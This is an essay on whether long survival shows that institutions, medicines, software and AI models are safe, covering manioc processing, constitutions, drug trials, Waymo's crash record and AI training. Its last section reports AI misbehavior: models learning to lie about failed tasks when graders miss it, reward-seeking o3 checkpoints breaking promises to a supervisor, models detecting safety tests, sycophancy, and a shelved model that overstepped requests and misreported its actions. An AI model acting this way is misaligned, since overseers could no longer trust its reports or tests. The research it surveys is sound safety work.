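A person who sues a neighbour relies on rules of evidence and appeal that developed over centuries, and even the judge may not know why some of them exist. People often rely on customs about food, marriage and property in the same way. Unlike an organ such as the liver, these systems consist of things people do, so people can copy them, complain about them and change them.

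### Burke and Hayek on inherited practices

The Irish-born politician Edmund Burke made the classic case for trusting such systems in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He thought each person's own stock of reason was small, and that people did better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". He also warned that a reform may look excellent at first and end badly, because the effects of political change can take a long time to appear. He therefore wanted people to be extremely cautious about pulling down an institution that had served tolerably for ages.

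The economist Friedrich Hayek described in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) and later books how useful rules can spread without anyone understanding why they work. Groups adopt different rules, often for bad reasons or none. Groups with better rules grow, attract newcomers or are imitated, and their rules spread as a result. Hayek had earlier made a similar point about prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers use less of it without knowing what caused the shortage.

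If Burke and Hayek are right, an old practice may hold knowledge that nobody can state, and someone who drops it because he can't see the point is throwing away evidence. This conclusion about the survivor can be sound, as it was for the old bridge, but only if practices really competed and the competition removed the harmful ones.

### Manioc

Joseph Henrich, who studies the evolution of human culture, gives the best-known example in *The Secret of Our Success*. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon eat bitter manioc (cassava), a root that releases hydrogen cyanide. The women scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. The work takes about a quarter of their day. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints much of Henrich's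 chapter.

Boiling manioc root without the other processing steps would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but leave enough cyanide to cause goitre, nerve damage or paralysis after years of eating it. Henrich imagines a mother who tests the method by dropping steps. The food still tastes fine and she has more time for her children, but years later her family falls ill and she has no obvious reason to blame the manioc. Her neighbours can't warn her, because people who process manioc properly have hardly ever seen anyone poisoned, so she would have done better to copy her elders without asking why.

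Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubted that the Tukanoans copy blindly. The most laborious steps have obvious benefits, since they remove the bitterness and prevent violent sickness. The wait at the end is harder to explain, so they emailed Darna Dufour, who had done most of the research on Tukanoan manioc. She replied that the delay gives the bread a sourdough taste and a better texture, and that people often remark on how well a woman makes it. Waiting also takes little effort. Mercier and Morin granted that the Tukanoans might like the taste only because they grew up with it, and suggested offering people from other cultures bread made with and without the wait.

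Even if they are right, the method is opaque in the relevant sense, because the Tukanoans don't know that it protects them from slow poisoning. But in that case the protection is partly luck, since people were selecting for good bread and the steps that improved it happened to make it safer.

The Tukanoans are also a success that Henrich picked out. Manioc reached Africa from the Americas in the sixteenth century, and some people there still eat it with too much cyanide. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* (2024) describes konzo, a sudden paralysis of the legs that is linked to a monotonous diet of bitter manioc and has affected many people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Children in the affected areas can have impaired cognition even without the paralysis. When researchers tried the usual processing method from the Congolese island of Idjwi, it brought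 cyanide below the safety limit within four days, yet the islanders' urine showed high exposure. *Revisiting Konzo Risk Factors in Three Areas Differently Affected by Spastic Paraparesis* suggests that people follow the whole method for manioc they sell but take shortcuts at other times. Malnutrition also seems to be a major factor in konzo.

A reader of Mercier and Morin's post quoted the physician Hans Rosling on an outbreak of paralysis he investigated in Mozambique in 1981. Everyone knew that manioc needed three days of processing, and the tradition had worked as long as people were able to follow it. But after a terrible harvest, the government was paying record prices for processed manioc, and farmers sold all they had, came home hungry and ate raw roots from the field.

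### Faster wheels without better theories

Experimenters can watch a practice improve among people who don't understand it. In 2019, Maxime Derex and his colleagues asked French students to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. The wheel's speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle and on the position of its centre of mass. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two settings and their results.

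The average speed on a student's last try rose from 124 metres an hour for the first student in a chain to 146 for the fifth. The fastest possible speed was about 154, so the chains achieved roughly 70% of the available improvement. Afterwards, the students predicted which wheel would win in each of ten pairs, and the fifth students scored no better than the first.

In another 14 chains, the students could also pass on a written theory. Their wheels improved at about the same rate, but most of the theories were wrong or incomplete. Students who inherited a theory about one of the two factors learned more about that factor and less about the other, probably because they tried a narrower range of settings.

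Olivier Morin, who was not involved in the experiment, praised it in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* but said that imperfect understanding isn't the same as no understanding. The students avoided settings that made the wheel worse in both respects, so they weren't tinkering at random.

This is good evidence for Hayek's mechanism where results are quick and easy to measure. The students saw a time after every run and earned more for a faster wheel, so the wheels got faster. If the faster wheels had also been slowly damaging the track, the students would have kept choosing them.

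### New organisations and constitutions

Researchers have to count the institutions that died to find out how much competition the old ones have survived. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that new organisations are more likely to die than old ones because their members are often strangers, they have no settled routines, and they need money quickly. He called this the "liability of newness". Freeman, Carroll and Hannan supported his argument in 1983 by finding that the death rates of American labour unions, semiconductor companies and newspapers fell with age.

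Many such studies also had a survivorship problem. As Yang and Aldrich (2017) pointed out in *"The liability of newness" revisited*, researchers usually took their firms from official registers, which never list a business that collapses while its founders are still setting it up. Yang and Aldrich instead used a survey of Americans who were just starting a business, with yearly interviews until 2011. Among 1,030 ventures, the risk of failure began at 3.1% a month and had halved by the fortieth month. In a study of firms registered with Munich's Chamber of Commerce, the monthly risk never rose above 1.8%.

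The risk of failure seemed to fall partly because of what founders did after starting, not only because weak ventures dropped out. Yang and Aldrich found that ventures lasted longer if their founders went on to raise more money, establish routines and win outside recognition. These later efforts mattered more than what the founders had at the start. This held after allowing for revenue. But founders probably work harder on a business that already looks promising, so some of the effect may still come from weak ventures dropping out.

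National constitutions also tend to be short-lived. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) draws on a list of 792 constitutions adopted since 1789. Their average lifespan was 17 years, about 7% lasted less than two years, and the chance of lasting fifty years was 19%. In a later count by Ginsburg and Melton, reported by The Local, only 14 of some 900 constitutions had lasted a century. The American constitution is therefore a very unusual example to have in mind when thinking about constitutions in general.

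A constitution's risk of being replaced does not fall steadily with age. The 2007 paper found that the risk peaked at about ten years and again at about thirty-five, and eased only near fifty. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, found a single peak at fifteen years and a risk about a quarter lower by age fifty, according to the blog I-CONnect. That drop is much smaller than the one in the worked example, where a 200-year-old system was 44 times safer than a new one. Countries sometimes replace even very old constitutions, as Sweden did in 1974 after 165 years.

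### States that grew more fragile

By contrast, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found in *The vulnerability of aging states* that the risk of a premodern state ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its formation and then levelled off. They used two databases, of 324 and 291 states. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) quotes their conclusion that new states had "some benefit of youth" that faded. The possible causes Scheffer and colleagues list include damage to the land, growing inequality and rulers who took more and more from their subjects.

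Older systems are safer on average when the fragile ones drop out and the rest stay as they were. If the rest are also wearing out, the risk can rise with age even while the weakest disappear. Suppose a state's yearly risk of ending climbs evenly from 0.2% at its founding to 0.8% at age 200. Someone who chose a 200-year-old state over a 20-year-old one because of its age would be choosing about three times the risk. The old state's survival may well show that it was better built than rivals that fell early, but not that it is safer now than a young state.

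The finding is too uncertain to justify replacing the old rule with its opposite. Historians disagree about when many states began and ended, and an "ending" could be anything from a new ruling elite to a full collapse. States that lasted only a few years may have left too little trace to enter a database, which would make young states look safer than they were, much as the registers did for new firms. Samuel Arbesman's earlier study of 42 empires found that the risk of ending was the same at every age, while a study of 22 Chinese dynasties found that their lifetimes followed a power law, which implies that the risk falls with age. *Paradise Lost?*, a study of American communes between 1609 and 1965, found evidence that communes both matured and decayed as they aged. People therefore can't infer much from an institution's age until they know how lifetimes are distributed among institutions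 of that kind.

### Few trials and many copies

Institutions also meet the filter conditions poorly in other ways. Selection acts separately on millions of living bodies, but there have been only a few hundred constitutions, and their drafters borrow from each other. Elkins and colleagues found that countries tend to adopt new constitutions soon after their neighbours do, and that many countries copied Mexico's 1917 constitution.

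If n copies of a design tend to succeed or fail together, they are worth fewer than n separate trials. With a correlation r between the fortunes of any two, the equivalent number of independent trials is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Fifty countries with copied constitutions, whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, would provide about as much evidence as two unconnected countries. But a copied institution already has a record in other countries, which is some evidence that it will work if the new country resembles the ones where it succeeded.

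Failure doesn't reliably remove an institution either. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and the one it replaced, so much of the old document usually carries over. The Dominican Republic has had 29 constitutions since 1844, more than any other country, and by their measure its government stayed authoritarian throughout. Counting these as 28 failures followed by a success would be badly misleading.

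### Slavery and foot-binding

The worst problem is that an institution can last because of the harm it does. Babylonian law had rules about slaves in about 1750 BC, and slavery remained legal in Brazil until 1888. Few institutions have lasted longer or appeared in more places. The enslaved could seldom leave, and owners used violence to keep them, so slavery survived because it enriched the owners, even though it was ruinous for the enslaved. Competition between groups didn't necessarily help, since a slave-owning state could conquer its neighbours and enslave them too.

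Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for about nine centuries, breaking the toes and folding them under the sole. The harm was well known. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that the practice lasted because a family that stopped alone would struggle to find husbands for its daughters. Reformers founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Where these societies spread, the custom largely disappeared within a generation or so. If that explanation is right, foot-binding lasted without any hidden benefit, because no family wanted to be the first to stop.

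In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), Hayek said he did not claim that traditions were good because they had survived, any more than he would claim that cockroaches have moral value because they have been around so long. But people who defer to old practices usually want more from them than survival.

Political regimes can also last by coercion. *Cliophysics*, a study of how long regimes survive, suggests that autocracies increase repression as their risk of failure grows. This is an interpretation of failure rates, not a direct observation. If it is true, some of the longest-lived autocracies are those that became harshest, and their subjects may be better off when those regimes fall. The researchers who studied ageing states say that many premodern states were grossly unequal and predatory, and that the collapse of some left most people more prosperous.

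### Correction as well as selection

A defender of old institutions can reply that these can change as well as survive or fail, because people inside them can complain, leave or demand reform. In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman called complaining "voice" and leaving "exit", and argued that both can alert an organisation to its decline. A court that kept reaching absurd results faced appeals and angry petitions, and sometimes Parliament changed the law. Such an institution may be good because people repaired it, even if few of its rivals ever failed. Burke would have agreed, since he thought a state had to be able to change in order to preserve itself. He also drafted a plan to regulate the slave trade and eventually end it.

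Some evidence supports this reply. Elkins and colleagues estimated that a constitution has a 70% chance of lasting fifty years if it is easy to amend, compared with 13% if it is hard to amend. Ginsburg and Melton thought that Norway's constitution had lasted 200 years mainly because Norwegians could change it. A University of Exeter comment on the ageing of states likewise mentions societies that came through crises and lived much longer, but "had to reinvent themselves in the process".

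The people who change an institution aren't always the ones it harms. Elkins and colleagues argue that flexible constitutions survive partly because ambitious leaders can amend them instead of discarding them. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia had term limits relaxed so that they could run again. The constitutions survived, but with a weaker check on power. Enslaved people resisted slavery, but it was abolished only after thousands of years in which their complaints had little influence.

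People also have to notice a harm and trace it to its cause before they can complain about it. A litigant knows when he has lost a case and can usually read the judgment, but someone who slowly loses the use of her legs may never suspect her food, so complaints don't lead to a safer recipe. The defender's reply is therefore strongest for institutions whose failures are visible to people who can fix them, and weakest for the opaque practices that Henrich thinks people should take on trust.

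Repeated correction also makes an institution's age harder to interpret. In Elkins and colleagues' comparison, the versions of a constitution before and after a year with amendments correlated at 0.98. If thirty such changes compounded, the correlation with the original would be 0.98^30, or about 0.55, nearly as low as for a replacement. A court founded in the Middle Ages may now have hardly any of its original procedures. The fact that losing parties still appeal, and sometimes win, is better evidence that the court is reliable today than its age is.

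## What tests and short track records can show

Drug companies run trials because they can't wait two hundred years to find out whether a new medicine is safe. If months of testing can reveal as much about a new system as centuries of use revealed about an old bridge, the system's lack of history may not matter much. Tests are a good substitute for a long history when the failures people worry about are common, but a much weaker one when those failures are rare or slow to appear.

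### Medicines that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine rightly uses many treatments whose workings are unknown. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and researchers still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. London thought doctors should likewise judge AI systems by their accuracy in careful tests. He called a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones a "lethal prejudice".

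He also gave cases where a plausible explanation did harm. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until a series of trials disproved the theory. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The researchers stopped the trial early because these participants were getting cancer and dying more often than the comparison group.

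London's argument is better than the reassuring argument about livers and courts, because London names the evidence. Doctors once relied on aspirin's record, since it was on sale for decades before randomised trials became common, but the case for aspirin and lithium now rests on trials. Age alone was never a good guide in medicine, since doctors bled their patients for some two thousand years. Approved drugs are also survivors. London noted that about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and that half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there. But regulators require each new drug to pass its own trials, however well aspirin turned out.

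The philosopher Berman Chan replied in 2023 that lithium is a poor comparison for an opaque model. A doctor who prescribes lithium doesn't know how it works, but she knows why she chose it for this patient. She can look up who took part in the trials and how many improved, and judge whether her patient is similar. When a model recommends a treatment, she may not know which facts about the patient led to it. The model might propose a drug for a condition that no published trial of that drug covers. Chan would allow doctors to use such models if they can confirm the answer independently, as a writer does with a spelling checker, or if the patient has little to lose.

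Chan was mainly concerned with the explanations doctors owe patients. His reply is less convincing as an objection to relying on tests, because researchers can test the model itself in a trial and publish who took part. A doctor would then know about the model roughly what she knows about lithium.

However, a model's results may not carry over to new patients as well as a drug's do. Grote (2023) pointed out in *The Allure of Simplicity* that a model can malfunction when a hospital uses different cameras, labels its data differently or treats a different population. He cited a study of models that had learned to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many relied on clues unrelated to the disease, such as text on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders.

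London's proposals partly allow for this. He wanted regulators to approve a model only for tasks on which it had proved accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. One of his examples is a network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The rating was correct, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the same ratings to decide who needed intensive care could have withheld it from asthmatic patients, who were surviving because of that care.

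Even an accurate model helps patients only if doctors respond to it sensibly, as Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argued in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. A trial therefore has to measure patients' health as well as the model's accuracy. The trial can be small if the difference in outcomes is large. For the two surgeons in Hinton's puzzle, about 200 operations each would usually be enough to show the difference in their cure rates.

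### Harms that drug trials miss

Trials are worse at finding rare harms. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 through 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 (32%) had at least one later safety event. The events included 61 new boxed warnings, the most prominent kind the FDA requires, and 59 public safety notices, but only three withdrawals.

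Three withdrawals out of 222 is a good result for a filter. The 32% is also less bad than it sounds, because many patients can avoid or accept the risk that a new warning describes. But the count includes only harms that somebody noticed and traced to the drug.

The median time from approval to a drug's first safety event was 4.2 years. Some of these harms probably took years to develop, while others may have appeared early but in too few patients for anyone to see a pattern. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an earlier estimate that a drug has a 20% chance of getting a new boxed warning or being withdrawn over 25 years.

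Downing and colleagues found that safety events were about 2.2 times as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval, which lets companies sell drugs for serious diseases based on early signs of benefit. But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest, so a fast review wasn't a bad sign in itself. A later study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, found safety actions after approval for 36 of 52 new cancer drugs, or 69%. It also counted more routine warnings, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 32%.

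Trials often miss rare harms because they include too few people. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. If 3,000 people take it in a trial, there is a 74% chance that it will cause no cases at all. If a million people then take the drug, it will cause about 100 cases. Even if one case did occur in the trial, it might not reveal the problem, because people who don't take the drug also sometimes get liver failure.

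More patients would help a trial detect rare harms but not delayed ones. If the damage starts in the fifth year, a one-year trial will miss it whether it has 3,000 patients or 300,000.

### What a clean run proves

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians find a 95% upper bound on p by asking which failure rate would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

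(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If 300 trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million takes three million.

The bound means that if the failure rate were any higher than 3/n, n trials without a failure would happen less than one time in 20. It doesn't mean that the rate is 3/n, or that there is a 95% chance that the rate is lower. A system whose failure rate was exactly 3/n would still have a 95% chance of failing at least once in the next n trials.

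People who rely on a system usually want to know how long it will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked this out for a program with a constant but unknown failure rate. They described what an observer believes before the test with two numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the program will run for at least another t hours is

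((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a.

For somebody who starts with almost no idea of the failure rate, a is 1 and b is 0, and the formula becomes

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. It has a 91% chance of lasting another 100 hours but only a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. To be 95% sure that it will run for the next 1,000 hours, the observer would need to have seen 19,000 hours without a failure. The 50% chance matches the simple Lindy guess for a similar reason, which is that sturdy and fragile programs both pass short tests.

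If a is 1, b acts like a number of failure-free hours that the observer credits to the program before the test begins. To get even odds of a million more hours without failure from a 1,000-hour test, the observer has to start with a credit of 999,000 hours, so the test adds almost nothing to what he already believed.

A good record on earlier projects doesn't justify enough confidence either. If a company's method produced a reliable enough program in each of its last ten projects, and nobody knew beforehand how good the method was, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the chance of another success at 11/12, or about 92%. That may be fine for a booking system, but it is far too low for a program that flies an aircraft.

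### A million years of testing

People demand more reliability from aircraft software than testing can practically show. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that met it would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing. The first failure would take about 1.14 million years to appear with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

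They also considered whether engineers could save time by fixing bugs as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years at normal running speed. The bugs that cause the most failures are usually found first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it prevents fewer failures.

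Bridge engineers can save time by testing with a heavy load. Littlewood and Strigini explained that software testers usually can't do this, because software tends to fail on particular, unexpected combinations of inputs rather than when a measurable load gets too high. A program that handles a seemingly harder case may still fail on an easier one.

Faster computers have since allowed far more tests to be run in simulation. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their earlier paper and accepted that this had helped. But with so many tests, the main doubt becomes whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that checks the answers can detect a wrong one. They thought their basic message still held, although they denied ever having set a fixed limit on what tests could show.

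One sensible response is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cited guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 tests without a failure would support that figure. Separate safety mechanisms then have to provide the rest of the protection. Where people already fail often, as they do in some kinds of surgery, even a moderately reliable machine can reduce the risk, and ordinary testing can show that it does.

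### Waymo's 271 million miles

Driverless taxis have been around for much less time than bridges, but they have already driven many miles. Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and about 1,025 for human drivers.

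The result for more severe crashes is also strong. Through March 2026, Waymo reported 94% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had, or 47 fewer. That implies about three such crashes for Waymo's cars, compared with about 50 for human drivers. With three observed crashes, the 95% upper bound on the expected number is about 7.8. Even at that bound, Waymo's rate would be about 84% below the human one, provided that Waymo has estimated the human rate fairly.

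An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers. It counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

Deaths are harder to judge because they are so much rarer. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so they would have had about 2.7 over Waymo's distance. Suppose Waymo's cars had been in none. The upper bound on their fatal crash rate would be

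3 / 271.3 million ≈ 1.1 per 100 million miles,

which is about the human average. So even a perfect record over that distance could not show, on its own, that Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than people do. One fatal crash would raise the bound to about 1.7, and two would raise it to about 2.3. These counts are hypothetical, since Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries.

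To show in this way that its fatal crash rate was 80% below the human one, Waymo would need to drive 1.5 billion miles without a fatal crash. It added about 51 million miles between April and June 2026, and at that pace it would need about six more years. Even a fleet that really was 80% safer would probably fail the test, because it would average three fatal crashes over that distance and have only a 5% chance of having none.

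Many fatal crashes are serious crashes that turned out slightly worse, so Waymo's 94% fall in serious crashes is probably good evidence of fewer deaths, as long as the same situations cause both kinds of crash. But a fault that appears only at high speed could kill people while barely changing the total number of serious crashes.

### The freeway ban

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that after incidents in May 2026, Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide, made corrections and gradually resumed them from late July. It also reports that on 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

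On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides in every city but kept driving on surface streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week.

These trips involved no injuries or collisions, so they would count as crash-free miles in Waymo's statistics. The ban doesn't refute the record on city streets, which is still impressive, but it shows how a record can leave out what people most need to know.

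### When the bound can be trusted

The 3/n bound assumes that each trial is a separate chance to fail. The three cars on Route 101 presumably ran much the same software, so they may have revealed one fault three times. Near-duplicate tests can also make a clean record look larger than it is. If a tester writes 30 situations and rewords each one 100 times, he has 3,000 tests and an apparent bound of 0.1%. But if the system always treats the rewordings alike, he has only 30 separate tests, and the bound is about 10%.

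The trials must also resemble later use. An earlier version of Waymo's safety page compared its cars with human drivers on surface streets, which is weak evidence about freeway safety. If only 1% of Waymo's miles had been on freeways, a clean freeway record would give a bound 100 times weaker than the same record over all its miles. Results also differ between cities. The insurance institute found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). A language model can also behave differently in a test than in later use if it detects that it is being tested.

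A third assumption is that the system stays the same. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles. Changes are usually meant as improvements, but Littlewood and Strigini warned that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the harm from a bad fix has no upper limit. Their example of very reliable software was the American telephone network, whose switches reportedly met a target of at most three minutes of downtime a year before a huge outage on 15 January 1990. Engineers traced the outage to a fault in a recent software update. Anyone who didn't know whether a new version was better or worse than the last would have to start counting again from zero.

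Finally, somebody has to notice the failures. If the people checking a system's answers catch only a fraction d of its mistakes, a clean run of n trials gives a bound of about

3 / (nd).

With 3,000 trials and checkers who catch one mistake in ten, the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. This matters most for opaque systems whose answers are hard to verify, because a subtly wrong diagnosis or legal opinion can look just like a right one. Testers can't estimate d from the clean record, but they can plant known mistakes among the answers and count how many the checkers find. Real mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones, though.

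## How newly trained AI models are selected

AI developers can answer the survivorship objection by arguing that their models are survivors too. Before release, training corrects a model an enormous number of times and testers try to make it misbehave. The developer can also withdraw it afterward. A new model may therefore have passed a filter as strict as the one old bridges passed, in much less time. Whether it has depends on whether the four filter conditions hold: variants differ in risk, failure removes them, they fail in the ways people care about, and later use resembles earlier conditions.

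### Training, testing and withdrawal

A language model starts with random weights and learns to predict the next word in a text. If it gives the actual next word a probability p, its error, or loss L, is −log p. A computer works out how a tiny change in each weight w would alter the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w,

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. This procedure, called gradient descent, continues over trillions of words.

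Gradient descent corrects a single model a little at each step, so it is more like amending a constitution than like natural selection. It removes a vast number of ways to predict badly, but how well a model predicts has little to do with how harmful it is. If a training text contains a poison recipe, a model that predicts the recipe correctly has a lower loss on that text than one that doesn't.

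Developers then train the model on its behavior. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts a task many times, a grader (often another program) scores each attempt, and the weights shift to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection because strategies compete. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning often selects among strategies the model had already picked up from the texts it was first trained on, and that improving those strategies sometimes mattered less than selecting among them.

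Developers then test the models before release. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI uses fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, and automated agents that look for misbehavior.

Developers sometimes withdraw a model that has passed their tests. In April 2025, OpenAI took back an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and it later wrote that training on users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed. Withdrawal works only while the developer controls every copy, because people who have downloaded a model's weights can keep running it.

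### What graders miss

Training on behavior removes what graders penalize, which may not be what harms people. Suppose a model that fails a task earns 0.2 points for admitting it, 1 point for a false claim of success that the grader believes, and 0 for one the grader catches. If the grader catches 85% of false claims, lying earns 0.15 points on average, so training makes it rarer. If the grader catches only 70%, lying earns 0.3 points on average and becomes more common, even though most lies fail.

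The effect can be large. Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of lying by e^Δ, where Δ is how many more points lying earns than admitting failure. If a model starts out lying about its failures 1% of the time, after 50 rounds it would lie about them 60% of the time with the weaker grader and under 0.1% of the time with the stronger one.

A model may also learn to work out what its grader will reward and provide it, which researchers call reward-seeking. Reward-seeking doesn't always involve cheating. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could rig a coding test but refrains because a grader would probably catch it. The model behaves as intended, but for the wrong reason. A test can't distinguish it from an honest model as long as the grader rewards honesty.

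Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish models that follow their developer from models that follow their grader. They trained two copies of a model on separate sets of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. A model that follows its developer should keep the promise when the leadership prefers honesty, whereas one that follows its grader should keep it when the grader prefers honesty.

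The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded task completion, but 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The difference between the two conditions therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

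Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend on average across 14 coding evaluations, for choices as trivial as whether to use single or double quotation marks. When the documents set users against the leadership, or either of them against European law, the model's preferences changed comparatively little during training. The researchers also tested their method on three models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or the leadership, and it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

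These results don't show that the o3 model OpenAI released would behave this way, since the tested versions had no safety training. They also apply only to the kinds of task in the experiments. For a course project, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the work on Olmo 3, an open model, and didn't find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). The two models had different training, so both results may be right.

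Reinforcement learning might favor reward-seeking even if no developer wants it. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model.

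If a developer spreads 10,000 training attempts evenly over 100 kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind can gain from 100 attempts, while a habit of trying to work out what the grader will reward can gain from all 10,000. In the toy model, sufficiently varied training could make reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at first. That would be a problem for developers, who vary training partly so that good behavior will carry over to new tasks.

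*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also reports that recent models often suspect they are being tested. A clean result may then show only how a model behaves when it thinks somebody is checking. Højmark and colleagues taught their models about the grader through training documents partly to avoid this problem. When they stated the grader's preference in the instructions instead, some models treated it as a trap.

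### The model OpenAI shelved

Safety tests do keep some models from being released. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but in late September it confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Tests had shown that the model could go beyond what users asked of it and misreport its own actions, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

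People care about failures like these, so in this case the filter removed a model for the right reason. But OpenAI gave up a model that was meant to handle more complex tasks with less human help in both ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

But one rejection is weak evidence of how many faulty models pass. The rejection also means GPT-6.1 Astra still had these faults after all its training, so the earlier filters had missed or even encouraged them.

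Much depends on what a developer does after a failure. Suppose a faulty model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the developer makes 20 slightly different versions without curing the fault, and each has a separate 5% chance, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

Users would see only the version that passed. They would need to know how many versions had failed before it, just as investors need to know how many funds a company runs.

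Shelving a model also leaves behind the data, code and methods that produced it. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats these as a recipe that developers select and pass on from one generation of models to the next. In its mathematical model, selection among recipes can fail if training improves performance on a stand-in measure but worsens it in real use.

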